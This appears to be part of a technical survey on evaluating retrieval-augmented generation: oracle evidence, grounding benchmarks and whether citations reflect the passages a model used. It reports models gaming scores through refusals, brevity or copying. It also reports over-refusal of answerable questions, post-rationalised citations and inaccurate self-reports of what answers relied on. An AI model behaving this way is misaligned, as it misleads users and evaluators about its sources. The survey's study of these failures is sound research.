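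Some of the model's apparent failures may then have been reasonable. It declined to answer in 24% of its failed oracle cases, which would be right if the passage mentioned the answer only in another context. The scoring was also strict, and accepting longer or partly matching answers raises the 14.6% to about 21%. But the choice of passage can't excuse the error of a 3-billion-parameter model that, when asked which country the Jutland Peninsula is in, described the peninsula as "a large body of water".

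The finding that passages distract small models is better supported. On 200 questions, the 3-billion-weight model scored 19.5% without passages and 12.5% with search results, even when the prompt allowed it to rely on its own knowledge. The loss on the known questions is weaker evidence, because models score 100% on them without passages by definition and any change to the prompt could only lower that score. Part of that loss may also come from lucky guesses.

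Differences in task and model strength account for much of the conflict. When a strong generator answers questions whose facts are spread across several documents, missing evidence is usually the larger source of error. A small generator may fail even when given a single passage, and the harder its instructions are, the more of its errors remain after perfect retrieval.

### How oracle evidence can flatter the generator

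An oracle run usually gives the generator passages that are both better and easier to use than those a search would return. They are short and contain little that competes with the answer. A high oracle score therefore shows that the generator can use clean evidence, but not that it could use the same evidence mixed with other search results.

Ying and colleagues measured this by supplying the needed knowledge in three forms. Each question came with a fixed set of documents, 6.5 on average, taken from the literature around a recent theoretical paper. Some documents contained the concepts needed for the answer, and others were on the topic but useless. The averages for 14 models were:

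| Evidence in the prompt | Correct | Wrong |
|---|---|---|
| List of the needed concepts | 75.4% | 24.6% |
| Relevant documents only | 62.9% | 37.1% |
| Relevant documents and distractors | 51.2% | 48.8% |

The share of errors attributed to the generator doubles from the first row to the last, although any of these conditions could reasonably be called oracle evidence, since each was meant to include what the question requires. The models did slightly better with no evidence (55.9%) than with documents and distractors.

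The effect of distractors varied greatly between models. GPT-5.2's score fell only from 71.4% to 71.1%, while Gemini 3 Pro's fell from 68.3% to 53.7%. GPT-5.2's small drop agrees with what Sourati and colleagues found, that the newest models lose little when they receive other pages along with the right ones.

Two design choices affect the size of these gaps. Ying and colleagues cut texts longer than 30,000 characters down to their beginning and end to keep prompts manageable, so a needed concept may sometimes have been lost from the middle. They also selected questions that a test model had failed three times without the concepts. With the concepts, the same model had to answer correctly at least once in three attempts and, as a rule, fail at least once. This selection favours questions on which the concepts help a lot but do not guarantee a correct answer.

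The retail experiment has the cleanest evidence and the highest scores. The system of Choi, Hwang and colleagues plans a series of steps, queries five database tables and searches three collections of text. On the hardest questions that combine both kinds of source, it scored 25.5%. Its score rose to 44.4% when it was given the correct plan, 46.9% when given the correct result of each intermediate step, and 98.7% when given the evidence for every step.

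The form of the evidence may explain much of the last figure. The people who checked the benchmark saw the rows returned by the correct database queries and short extracts from the texts. If the generator received the same material, it could answer a question about a seller's total revenue by repeating a total that had already been calculated, $11,296.83. In a normal run, the system had to choose the right table and write a query that added up the right orders. For questions about texts, it had to search 43,140 documents, including customer inquiries that average 5,730 characters. The experiment shows convincingly that obtaining the evidence was the main difficulty, but it is weaker evidence that the generator would cope with realistic search results.

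This study also shows that an answer can be wrong even when the retrieved evidence supports it. For each of 16,800 answers from ten generators, a judge checked whether the retrieved evidence supported every claim. A third of the answers failed, and 97% of those were wrong. But 43% of the wrong answers passed, and in an oracle run those would count as errors that better evidence could prevent.

An oracle run with one clean passage would also not show the harm that extra passages did in Muthyam's experiment. With five passages instead of three, the share of questions for which the retriever found a passage from the right source rose from 77.8% to 83.4%, but the share of exactly correct answers fell from 48.1% to 36.7%. The generator was old and small, and some of the longer prompts may have exceeded its 512-token limit.

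### Where researchers draw the line between the stages

Some of the disagreement is about terminology. Ying and colleagues use "retrieval loss" to mean the difference in score between the concept list and the documents with distractors, and it averaged 24.2 points. Their experiment involved no search, since the documents were already in the prompt, and the model failed to pick out or apply what it needed. Pandey would call this poor use of context, and under the definition of a generator used here, it is a generator error.

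Choi, Hwang and colleagues divide retrieval from writing differently. Their main difficulty is retrieving the evidence, but a language model plans the searches, writes the database queries and carries results from one step to the next. A better language model could therefore improve retrieval without any change to the search index. What it means to replace "the generator" in such a system depends on whether the new model also takes over the planning.

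In their April study, Elchafei and colleagues count the search as successful when it finds similar passages, while *The Bottleneck Is Retrieval, Not Reading*, from October, checks for every annotated fact. A search that finds one fact out of three could count as a success by the first measure and a failure by the second. The two methods could therefore trace an error in the same run to different stages, even when there is no dispute about what happened in it.

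A developer can avoid most of these difficulties by changing only what the retriever got wrong. If it returned ten passages and missed two needed facts, the developer can replace the two least useful passages with ones that contain those facts and leave the other eight in place. The prompt length and most of the distracting text then stay the same, so any improvement comes mainly from the added facts. The developer can also run the generator with only the needed passages to see how much the distracting text harms the answer. Each condition needs several runs with the same instructions.

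## How often answers go beyond evidence they are given

A benchmark can test dozens of generators on fixed evidence by supplying the document with the request. No search takes place, so any claim the document doesn't support comes from the generator, unless the judge made a mistake. As with oracle evidence, a good score doesn't guarantee that the generator will do well with ordinary search results.

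### FACTS Grounding

Google DeepMind (2024) introduced FACTS Grounding, a set of 1,719 human-written requests for answers, summaries or rewritten text in fields such as finance, medicine and law. Each request comes with a document of up to 32,000 tokens and an instruction to use only that document. In one, the user asks how window-cleaning robots work and what they mean for people who clean skyscrapers. The writers had to avoid requests that need expert knowledge or mathematical reasoning, so the scores may not carry over to questions such as those about company filings.

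The current version keeps the requests but has newer judges. Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues (2025), in *The FACTS Leaderboard*, describe the scoring:

1. Two judge models, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5, each compare the response with the document. One unsupported claim is enough to fail the whole response.
2. The same judges decide whether the response meets the user's request. If it doesn't, it fails as well.

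The score is the share of responses that pass, averaged over the two judges. These are some of the results from December 2025, with margins of error of two to three points:

| Model | Responses that passed |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 74.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 69.9% |
| GPT-5 | 69.6% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 69.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 62.1% |
| GPT-5.1 | 50.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 45.6% |
| o3 | 36.2% |

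Newer models did not always score higher. Gemini 3 Pro scored below Gemini 2.5 Pro, and GPT-5.1 scored almost 20 points below GPT-5. By March 2026, GPT-5.2 led with 76.2%, according to The Aggregate Digest's *AI Benchmark Digest* (2026). Developers have since released stronger models, so these figures describe recent models more than today's best.

A pass rate of 74% does not mean that 26% of claims are unsupported. Suppose every response contains 20 claims, each with the same independent chance of being supported. A chance of 98.5% per claim would already produce this pass rate:

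$$0.985^{20} \approx 0.74$$

Only 1.5% of claims would then be unsupported, and even fewer if some responses failed for not meeting the request.

### How much the judges matter

Cheng and colleagues compared several judges with human labels on 320 responses. Their reported percentages imply that people found 252 grounded and 68 ungrounded. The table gives the corresponding counts for the judges of the original and current benchmarks.

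| Judge | Version | Ungrounded responses caught (of 68) | Grounded responses wrongly failed (of 252) | Share of all responses passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | Original | 10 | 3 | 95.9% |
| GPT-4o | Original | 20 | 29 | 84.7% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Original | 19 | 54 | 77.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Current | 33 | 42 | 76.6% |
| GPT-5 | Current | 46 | 69 | 64.1% |

The current judges catch far more ungrounded responses, but they also reject many responses that people accepted. They agreed with the human labels in 76% and 72% of cases. A judge that passed every response would have agreed in 79% of cases but caught no ungrounded responses.

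Changing the judges would lower the average pass rate on these same 320 responses from 86% to 70%, compared with 79% under the human labels. This probably explains most of the drop between two published scores for Gemini 2.5 Pro. LLM Stats' *FACTS Grounding* lists a preview of the model at 87.8% under the original judges, and Gemini 2.5 Pro later scored 74.2% on the same requests. The two builds may differ, but the drop is not good evidence that the model got worse.

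Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5 also judged their own responses, and came second and third. Cheng and colleagues used judges from two companies because models tend to favour their own output. They also keep some of the requests private so that developers can't tune a model to the test. According to Google DeepMind's *FACTS Benchmark Suite* (2025), Kaggle, a Google-owned platform for data-science competitions, holds the private requests and runs the tests.

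### Vectara's leaderboard

Vectara, a company that sells RAG software, asks models to summarize more than 7,700 articles. It published the first results from the current version of this test just after Gemini 3 Pro came out. The articles range from 50 to 24,000 words, according to DEV.co's *hallucination leaderboard*, and the longest have about 32,000 tokens. The prompt forbids outside knowledge and inference, limits the summary to 20% of the article's length, and includes a refusal for models to give when the text is unusable.

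The company's own detector, HHEM, then scores each summary from 0 to 1, and a score below 0.5 counts as a hallucination. The published rate is the share of summaries scoring below 0.5. Refusals do not count towards this rate, but the leaderboard separately shows how many articles each model summarized.

Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite had the lowest rate, 3.3%. Gemini 3 Pro's rate was 13.6%, and GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4 were all above 10%. Several of the models with high rates reason at length before answering. These models may draw more inferences, and the prompt forbids even sound ones, but the leaderboard does not test this explanation.

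Hallucination rates were higher for longer articles and for technical ones, such as a manual on which pins control a device's startup. They were also much higher than on the leaderboard's previous set of 1,000 articles, so a model's old and new rates are not comparable. Outsiders can't easily check the detector's results because the articles are private, and Vectara sells both the detector and a tool for correcting hallucinations.

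### Why the rates cannot be compared

The company also runs a test called FaithJudge, in which a judge model assesses a new summary after receiving other summaries with errors marked by people. The FaithJudge rates below come from the *EMNLP 2025 FaithJudge Poster* (2025).

| Test | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| FACTS Grounding, responses that failed | 54.4% | 25.8% |
| FaithJudge, hallucination rate | 11.9% | 6.7% |
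| Vectara's leaderboard, hallucination rate | 5.6% | 7.0% |

GPT-4.1's rate varies almost tenfold across the three tests, and one model beats it on two of them but does worse on the third. The tests differ in several ways. FACTS can fail a response for evading the request, while the leaderboard excludes refusals from its calculation. FACTS also asks for long responses to varied requests, which gives a model more opportunities to make an unsupported claim. The detectors also differ in which inferences they treat as fair and which they treat as additions.

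None of these rates measures the share of claims that are unsupported. RAGChecker's 2024 rates are based on claims, but they also depend on what the retriever found. A developer can compare two models on the same version of the same test, but would need to check a second test before treating a small difference as real.

### Studies in which the search also varies

Google's FACTS Search gives the model a web-search tool instead of a document. All models use the same search engine, but each one decides what to search for and when to stop. A judge then compares the final answer with a reference answer.

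Models rank differently on the search questions than on fixed documents. Gemini 2.5 Pro came first in FACTS Grounding but answered only 63.9% of the search questions correctly, while o3 passed 36.2% of the grounding requests and answered 74.8% of the search questions correctly. Part of the reason may be that the search test checks for one short answer, so an unsupported detail beside it doesn't lower the score. The models all use the same search engine, which removes one difference between them, but a wrong answer can still come from a poor query or a misread page.

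Audits of finished products have the same difficulty. *Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh, Surani and colleagues, 2025), a Stanford study of legal research tools, put over 200 questions to products from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters and found that they hallucinated between 17% and 33% of the time. The study counted both false answers and answers that cited a source that did not support them. Its figures could therefore include answers that faithfully repeated a false statement from a source, which is not a grounding error. The study identified both poor retrieval and faulty reasoning as causes of failure, but the researchers could not rerun a tool with different passages, so the audit measures the risk to a lawyer better than it measures errors at either stage.

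The *MAM-AI* evaluation of medical answers can separate the stages because it used oracle evidence. In *Disentangling Faithfulness Hallucinations in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Mala, Gezici and Giannotti instead keep three models of 2 to 8 billion parameters unchanged and switch between keyword, semantic and combined searches, which should isolate the effect of the search. The size of that effect may not carry over to larger models.

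### Questions the documents could not answer

A question whose answer is not in the collection can isolate one generator error, the failure to abstain, even in a closed product.

Do Rosario, Younes and Pires (2026), in *Why RAGs Hallucinate*, tested three commercial RAG products in August 2026. All three are affiliated with CustomGPT.ai, which makes one of the products. They disclose this and have released their logs. The judges did not know which product had produced each answer.

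The study used 1,000 short factual questions, with one web document collected for each. A later check found that 18 of the documents did not contain the answer. These gaps were unplanned, but the researchers kept them to test whether the products would decline to answer. They uploaded all 1,000 documents to each product and asked every question three times, which gave 54 trials per product on the 18 questions.

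| | CustomGPT.ai | OpenAI | Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generator | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | GPT-5.4 | Gemini 3 Flash |
| Answered without an answer in the documents | 9 of 54 (16.7%) | 12 of 54 (22.2%) | 53 of 54 (98.1%) |
| Of these, factually correct | 6 | 6 | 33 |
| Declined although the documents had the answer | 9.8% | about 2% | about 0.2% |
| Correct answers to all questions | 86.6% | 94.8% | 96.8% |

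The paper's list of causes gives the violation rates as 0–98%, but the lowest measured rate is 16.7%. With only 18 different questions, the difference between CustomGPT.ai and OpenAI could easily be due to chance, but the gap between those two and Gemini could not.

Most of the unsupported answers were true, so an ordinary accuracy score would count them as correct. Do Rosario and colleagues attribute them to model memory. That is plausible, since Google DeepMind reports that Gemini 3 Pro, a larger model in the same family as the one tested, answers 72.1% of the same set of questions correctly without documents. Model memory would rarely contain the right answer to questions about a company's private documents, and Do Rosario and colleagues expect the same behaviour to produce fabrications there. They did not test this, but 20 of Gemini's 53 answers were wrong even though the questions were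 about public facts.

The paper attributes the differences to each product's policy when evidence is weak, which is to decline for CustomGPT.ai and to answer for Gemini. The experiment cannot show whether the policy comes from the product or from the language model inside it, because each product used a different model. Instructions do not explain the differences, because CustomGPT.ai's product declined most often without receiving any message about when to decline. OpenAI's and Gemini's systems received a message telling them to rely on the documents and how to decline, but CustomGPT.ai's platform could not accept it.

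For the 982 answerable questions, the test cannot show whether retrieval or writing caused an error. About 2% of the answers were wrong. Where the product reported its sources, nearly all the wrong answers had some attached: 98% for CustomGPT.ai and 100% for Gemini. OpenAI's product reported no comparable data. The paper concludes that the search usually found material that did not settle the question and the generator answered anyway. But an attached source may contain the answer, in which case the generator misread it. Gemini's 100% is also no evidence of the cause, because its system attached sources to practically every answer, right or wrong.

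The evidence on abstentions is similarly ambiguous. CustomGPT.ai's product declined to answer 289 times when the documents contained the answer, and in 258 of these cases it returned no citations. The paper interprets the missing citations as a sign that the search had found nothing. But an answer that declines has nothing to cite, so the generator may have received useful passages and cited none. In an earlier pilot that did examine the passages, the search had delivered the answer in a third of CustomGPT.ai's failures, and the generator had declined or answered wrongly.

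### Raising the score without improving the answers

The simplest way for a model to avoid unsupported claims is to refuse to answer. Ecosyste.ms' *Hallucination Leaderboard* shows that, on the older version of the summary leaderboard, Kimi K2 had a hallucination rate of 1.1% but summarized only 89.5% of the articles, so it produced summaries without hallucinations for about 88.5% of them ($0.895 \times 0.989$). A model that summarized every article with a 5% hallucination rate would do worse on the main measure but give users more summaries without hallucinations. For this reason, Vectara publishes the answer rate and left models that answered less than 95% of the time out of its chart of the best 25.

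FACTS Grounding counts an evasive response as a failure, so refusing cannot raise the score. For FACTS Search, Cheng and colleagues report accuracy both on all questions and on those a model attempted. Claude Opus 4.5 was slightly more accurate than Gemini 3 Pro on attempted questions (88.2% against 87.6%), but it attempted fewer questions and so answered fewer correctly overall (73.2% against 83.8%).

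Joren and colleagues found that models also often answer when the evidence is missing, so a test needs unanswerable questions. It also needs answerable ones, to measure how often a product refuses questions it should answer. In the August results, OpenAI's and CustomGPT.ai's products answered about equally few of the unanswerable questions, but CustomGPT.ai's refused about five times as many answerable ones.

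Do Rosario and colleagues combine the two kinds of question in a single score. A correct answer earns 1 point, a refusal 0, and a wrong answer costs 4. Any answer to one of the 18 unanswerable questions also costs 4, even if it is true. For an ordinary question, a system that believes its answer is correct with probability $p$ can expect

$$p - 4(1 - p)$$

points from answering, which is more than 0 only if $p > 0.8$. By this measure OpenAI's product scored 0.862, Gemini's 0.793 and CustomGPT.ai's 0.767, although Gemini's had given the most correct answers. With a penalty of 9 instead of 4, Gemini's fell behind CustomGPT.ai's. The size of the penalty is a judgment about how much harm a wrong answer does, so a hospital and a shop might reasonably rank the same products differently. A needless refusal costs only the point that a correct answer would have earned, which may be too little if the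 user then has to search the documents by hand.

Short answers have an advantage too. If 1.5% of a model's claims are unsupported, a response with 20 claims passes FACTS Grounding 74% of the time, but one with 5 claims passes 93% of the time. The benchmark limits this advantage by also checking whether a response meets the request. In one example of a response that fails this check, a user asks why a company's revenue fell in the third quarter, and the reply says only that the company faced challenges. The company's report supports that claim, but it doesn't explain the fall. A brief answer that just meets the request still benefits. Vectara publishes the average length of each model's summaries, so readers can see when a low hallucination rate comes with very short summaries.

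Copying also avoids unsupported claims, because a sentence taken from the document follows from it. A model asked for a summary could repeat the article's opening paragraph and omit the rest. The 20% limit in the leaderboard's prompt rules out returning the whole article, but an extract of that length would pass the detector even if it missed the main points. In FACTS Grounding, the judges can fail such an extract for not meeting the request. Neither test penalizes copying itself, and a quotation may be the best answer to a question about a contract's wording.

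## Whether a citation shows which passage the model used

A reader who finds a claim in the cited passage knows that the passage supports it. The model may still have written the claim from memory and then cited a passage that happened to agree.

### Correct and faithful citations

A citation is correct if the passage supports the claim, but it is faithful only if the model also relied on that passage. In *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024) set three conditions for a faithful citation: the passage must be among those retrieved, support the claim, and have causally affected it.

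Wallat and colleagues give the example of a question about the capital of Germany. One passage names Berlin as the capital, and another praises Berlin's nightlife. A model could answer "Berlin" from its training, without using either passage, and then find one that mentions the city to cite. They call this post-rationalization. If the model cites the first passage, the citation is correct but unfaithful, and the answer reads the same as one based on the passage. If it cites the second, the citation is both unfaithful and incorrect.

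Post-rationalization can hide a generator fault for a long time. Suppose a shop's documents allow returns within 30 days, and the model learned the same period in training from the shop's old website. Its answer is true, supported and correctly cited whether or not it uses the retrieved passage. If the shop then shortens the period to 14 days and updates its documents, a model that was relying on memory will still answer 30 days, perhaps citing the page that gives 14. The search found the right page both times, but a check of the first answer would have wrongly attributed the correct answer to retrieval.

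Wallat and colleagues consider citations unfaithful by design if a second search adds them after the answer is written. They therefore tested citations that the model produces itself, which could be faithful. Having the model write from preselected spans should make faithful citations more likely.

### The planting test

The test used Command R+, a 104-billion-parameter model that the company Cohere trained to answer with citations. For each question from Natural Questions, the model received five passages from Wikipedia. The test then had four steps:

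1. The model answers the question and cites its passages.
2. The researchers copy a cited statement from the answer, usually two to four tokens such as "Emperor penguin", and append it to a different passage.
3. The model answers again with the altered passage in its prompt.
4. The researchers check whether it now cites the altered passage for that statement.

A bare phrase at the end of an unrelated text is poor evidence. If the model cites that text anyway, Wallat and colleagues infer that it produced the answer first and then found a text with matching words.

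| Passage that received the copied words | Model cited it |
|---|---|
| Relevant according to the model, but not cited before | 57% |
| Cited before for something else | 55% |
| Random | 12% |

The paper's abstract reports that up to 57% of citations lack faithfulness. This figure comes from the first row and is the share of trials in which the model cited an altered passage, not the share of ordinary citations that are unfaithful. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) goes further and presents it as a finding about current RAG systems, although it comes from one model, one set of questions and one of three conditions.

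The condition with random passages is the cleanest test because those passages are connected to the statement only by the copied words. A passage about penguin sizes that now ends in "Emperor penguin" could look like real evidence. The 12% is 116 of 936 trials. The researchers prepared 1,344 trials but apparently counted only those in which the second answer repeated the original statement. Command R+ can also cite several passages for one statement, so in some trials it may have added a citation to the altered passage while keeping the original one.

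### A repetition with a control

In *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, Khan and Bhuyan (2026) repeated the test with a smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and about 500 questions from each of four datasets. Their prompt required exactly one citation per sentence, so the model could cite the altered passage for a sentence only by dropping the original citation. They copied four consecutive words from the answer each time.

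In one case the model correctly named Heath Ledger as the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited an article about Ledger. Khan and Bhuyan then appended "Heath Ledger plays the" to the plot summary of a Batman cartoon. The model gave the same answer but cited the cartoon's plot summary instead, although the article about Ledger was still in the prompt.

They also added a control, which is the same prompt without the copied words. The effect of planting is then

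$$P(\text{model cites the passage} \mid \text{words planted}) - P(\text{model cites the passage} \mid \text{control})$$

The results for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, in percentage points, were:

| Dataset | Words planted in an uncited passage | Words planted in a passage from another question |
|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 14.0 | 10.8 |
| QAMPARI | 9.1 | 4.4 |
| HAGRID | 14.8 | 7.6 |
| RAGTruth | 2.9 | 2.1 |

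For the uncited passages, the control rate must be zero. Deleting the four words restores the original prompt, and the model always picked the most probable next token, so it would repeat its original answer, which did not cite the passage for the claim. For passages from other questions, Khan and Bhuyan had to measure the control rate. Across all the models they tested, the control produced a citation in 17 of 7,625 trials.

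The control mattered most when Khan and Bhuyan planted words in a passage that the first answer had already cited for another sentence. They had chosen these passages for being cited, so the control rate is 100% if any citation of the passage counts. With the planted words, the model cited the passage in 79% to 90% of trials, which would look like a large effect without the control but is a drop of 10 to 21 points. When they counted only citations attached to the copied claim, the control rate was almost zero, and planting the words raised the citation rate by 10.6 to 19.7 points. The 55% in the original study comes from the same kind of passage, but Wallat and colleagues set out to count only citations for the copied statement, so the problem with counting any citation may not apply to their figure.

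Khan and Bhuyan summarize their result as roughly one unfaithful citation in seven on the three datasets based on Wikipedia. That fits Natural Questions and HAGRID, but the rate for QAMPARI is nearer one in eleven. Across the three datasets, 145 of 1,123 citations were unfaithful, or about one in eight. The rate was much lower on RAGTruth, which uses other web text and has longer answers, and Khan and Bhuyan could not explain why.

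### Training on correct answers

Khan and Bhuyan also tested three search agents, Search-R1, ReSearch and R-Search, that other researchers had trained from the same Qwen model. The training rewarded all three agents for correct final answers and also rewarded R-Search for steps of its search. None of the rewards depended on whether the agent cited the passage it had used.

The training did not detectably improve citations. Across the four datasets, Search-R1's rate differed from the original model's by −1.2 to +4.3 points, and ReSearch's by −1.6 to +0.8. R-Search was worse on all four, by 0.7 to 3.8 points, but only the 3.0-point difference on RAGTruth was statistically significant.

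These results rule out only large improvements. The experiment could reliably detect only changes of about 7 points or more, which is half the original rate on Natural Questions and more than the entire rate on RAGTruth. It also did not test how the agents cite when they run their own searches, because they had to answer from five fixed passages in an unfamiliar format. Search-R1 would normally have searched again, which may be why it declined to answer 52% of the QAMPARI questions, compared with 37% for the original model.

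### Whether a moved citation proves anything about the original

Khan and Bhuyan acknowledge that a citation might also move because the passage now contains the words they planted. The cartoon summary already mentioned the Joker, and with "Heath Ledger plays the" added at the end, a model told to use only the passages might reasonably treat it as a source.

The second answer also comes from a different run, so a moved citation does not prove that the original was unfaithful. The model could have relied on the article about Ledger in the first run and on the planted words in the second, in which case both citations would be faithful.

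A citation that doesn't move may also be unfaithful. A model that answers from memory and then cites the best match would probably keep citing the article about Ledger, because that article matches the answer better than four stray words do. The rate at which citations move is therefore neither an upper nor a lower limit on the share that are unfaithful. The test does show that a few matching words can be enough to decide which passage a model cites. The trials with passages from other questions are the best evidence of this, since nothing else connected those passages to the claim.

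Changing the fact in the cited passage is a more direct test. Wallat and colleagues reason that if a citation is faithful, changing that fact should change either the statement or the way the model arrives at it. Suppose an investigator edits P1 to say that Hemingway based *A Farewell to Arms* on the Spanish Civil War. If the model still writes "First World War" and cites P1, it is not taking the claim from P1. If the answer follows the edit, the model can use the passage, but it might still have answered from memory when the original passage agreed with what it had learned in training.

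### Removing passages at random

An investigator can remove parts of the evidence and measure how much less probable the answer becomes. *ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) uses this method to find the sources that led a model to write a statement, whether or not they support it.

Removing passages also helps trace unsupported claims. Suppose the Hemingway system dates *A Farewell to Arms* to 1926. A search for supporting passages would find none. If removing P3 makes "1926" much less probable, the model probably took the year of *The Sun Also Rises* from that passage. If no removal has any effect, the date more likely came from the model's memory.

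ContextCite works as follows:

1. Software splits the passages into $d$ sources, usually sentences, and keeps the answer fixed.
2. It removes a random half of the sources, on average, and has the model compute the probability $f$ of the same answer from the rest.
3. It repeats this, for example 32 times, and fits a linear formula to the results:

$$\ln\frac{f}{1-f} \approx b + \sum_{i=1}^{d} w_i v_i$$

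Here $v_i$ is 1 if source $i$ was present and 0 if it was removed. The weight $w_i$ is the source's influence score. The logarithm maps probabilities, which lie between 0 and 1, onto an unbounded scale. The fitting method sets most weights to zero, since usually only a few sentences matter. In one example about Antarctic weather, 32 runs were enough to identify two main sentences among 98.

To test the scores, Cohen-Wang and colleagues removed the highest-scoring sentences and measured the drop in the answer's probability. They used Llama 3 8B and Phi-3-mini on two question-answering datasets and one set of news summaries. With 32 runs, ContextCite matched or beat scores based on attention weights, gradients or similarity of wording. In another test, they hid malicious instructions in the context. When the instructions had changed the answer, ContextCite ranked them as the most influential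 source more than 95% of the time. This is strong evidence that the method can find what caused an answer, because the researchers had planted the cause themselves.

The method requires the probability that the model assigns to a given text. Anyone running an open model can compute this, but a service that returns only finished answers does not provide it.

### Comparing whole probability distributions

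Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Attributing Response to Context*, remove one sentence at a time and compare the model's probabilities for every possible next token, including those it did not write. The measure is the Jensen–Shannon divergence. For two distributions $P$ and $Q$ with average $M = \frac{1}{2}(P+Q)$, it is

$$\text{JSD}(P \,\|\, Q) = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\text{KL}(P \,\|\, M) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\text{KL}(Q \,\|\, M)$$

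where KL is a standard measure of how far one distribution departs from another. The result is 0 for identical distributions and at most 1 bit. The score of a sentence $c_i$ is the sum over all tokens of the answer:

$$\text{score}(c_i) = \sum_{j} \text{JSD}\big(p(\cdot \mid C, q, m_{1:j-1}) \,\|\, p(\cdot \mid C \setminus c_i, q, m_{1:j-1})\big)$$

In one example, a model read that mosquitoes have "a pair of wings" and answered that a mosquito has two wings. Removing the source sentence changed the model's output probabilities most at the word "two".

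Li and colleagues report an average accuracy gain of about 10.7% over earlier methods and speeds up to three times higher. The speed depends on the length of the evidence because each sentence needs its own run. A MuSiQue question comes with 94 sentences of evidence on average, so it takes about 95 runs, compared with 32 or 256 for ContextCite.

Li and colleagues counted a result as accurate when the top-ranked sentence was one that annotators had marked as evidence for the answer. This does not quite measure influence, because a method that picked such a sentence would be counted as accurate even if the model had answered from memory. They also found that removing the top-ranked sentence lowered the answer's probability most, which is better evidence that the method tracks influence.

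If every sentence scores below 0.02 bits, Li and colleagues recommend reporting that the model used no evidence passage. They suggest that in such cases the model answered from memory or received only irrelevant passages.

### When removing a passage changes nothing

A passage can also get a low score when another passage states the same fact. Suppose passages A and B share a fact, and the answer has a probability of 90% with either or both of them and 10% with neither. A method that removes one passage at a time then gives both a score of zero.

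ContextCite handles this case better because its random removals sometimes take out both copies. Fitting its formula to the four possible combinations gives A and B a weight of about 2.2 each. The advantage shrinks with more copies because a random removal rarely takes out all of them. With five copies, each weight would be about 0.27, and the fitting method might round it to zero. *One Fact, Many Places* (2026) examines this weakness in long documents that repeat a fact, for both single-region removal and a method based on many removals.

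The model can still answer from memory when a passage is removed, so every passage can score near zero, even one that the model used. Removal therefore shows whether the answer needed the passage, not whether the model used it. Knowing whether the answer needed the passage is usually more useful to an investigator asking whether a better or worse search would have changed the answer. Judging whether the citation is faithful requires knowing whether the model used the passage.

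High scores can also be misleading. Bouke points out that removing a passage shortens the prompt and shifts the text after it, which can change the probabilities even if the removed facts were irrelevant.

### Reading the model's internal activations

Van Dort and Heuss (2026), in *How Do LLMs Cite?*, argue that a model's inputs and outputs alone cannot show whether a citation is faithful. They propose instead to examine the model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing the text.

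Sun, Zang and colleagues (2024), in *ReDeEP*, had earlier used activations to detect hallucinations. Attention heads, the parts of a model that carry information from earlier text to later text, should reveal use of the passages. Feed-forward layers, which earlier research had linked to stored knowledge, should reveal use of memory. ReDeEP computes two scores for each token of the answer:

- *External context score*, $E$: for each selected attention head, the method takes the 10% of passage tokens that receive the most attention. It then measures how similar their average internal representation is to that of the new token.
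- *Parametric knowledge score*, $K$: for each selected feed-forward layer, the method converts the model's internal state before and after the layer into next-token probabilities. The Jensen–Shannon divergence between the two shows how much the layer changed them.

It combines these into a hallucination score, averaged over the answer:

$$H = \alpha \sum_{\text{layers}} K - \beta \sum_{\text{heads}} E$$

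The positive weights $\alpha$ and $\beta$ come from a regression. A high $H$ means that the feed-forward layers contributed much and the passages little.

ReDeEP's gains over other detectors on RAGTruth were modest. The better of its two versions reached an AUC of 0.746 for Llama 2 7B, compared with 0.729 for the best of the other detectors. The corresponding scores were 0.824 and 0.809 for Llama 2 13B, and 0.752 and 0.709 for Llama 3 8B. ReDeEP also does not identify which passage the model used.

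Sun and colleagues tested the scores against annotators' judgments of whether an answer contained hallucinations. This test counts a supported claim as truthful even if the model wrote it from memory, so the results do not show whether ReDeEP would catch an unfaithful but correct citation. The feed-forward layers contributed less when the model knew the right answer than when it hallucinated, so a low memory score is poor evidence that a claim came from the passages.

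The three methods need different levels of access:

| Method | What it computes | Access needed |
|---|---|---|
| ContextCite | Change in the answer's probability after random removals | Probability of a given text |
| Jensen–Shannon method | Change in all next-token probabilities after removing each sentence | Complete next-token probabilities |
| ReDeEP | Contributions of attention heads and feed-forward layers | Internal activations |

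In practice, the last two mostly restrict an investigator to open models.

Van Dort and Heuss studied more directly what leads a model to cite. They gave Llama 3.1 8B each short question twice, once with a passage containing the answer and once with an irrelevant passage. They then copied activations from one run into the other and measured whether the model became more likely to open a citation bracket or to end the sentence.

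For the question "What is the capital of Uganda?", the model's tendency to cite depended heavily on whether the passage mentioned Uganda. Replacing the activation at the word "Uganda" in the question could create or remove this tendency, even though both runs used the same question. The activation at the answer, "Kampala", was not among the most influential. Van Dort and Heuss conclude that the model may cite by matching names, in a process that runs alongside answering. That would explain why planted words can attract a citation. But they did not trace how the model produced the answer, so the two processes may overlap. They also studied only one fairly small model closely.

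### Asking the model what it used

Models are unreliable when asked directly what their answers relied on. In *Did the Model Use That?*, Zhou, Sang and colleagues (2026) gave eleven frontier models questions together with a user's suggested answer and asked them to state what their answer relied on. A suggestion counted as influential if the model gave the suggested answer when the suggestion was present, but at most once in four attempts when it was absent. Nine of the models disclosed 1% to 31% of influential suggestions. GPT-5 mini disclosed 71%, but it also reported relying on 65% of the suggestions that had made no difference.

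The score averages a model's accuracy on influential and non-influential suggestions, so guessing gives 0.50. The eleven models scored between 0.50 and 0.66. Zhou and colleagues then trained four open models on examples labelled by removal, which raised their scores to between 0.85 and 0.90. The training also covered retrieved passages and improved the models' statements about them, but the frontier models were tested only on suggestions. Because the labels come from removal, even a perfectly trained model would report only what its answer depended on and should leave out a passage that merely confirmed what it already knew.

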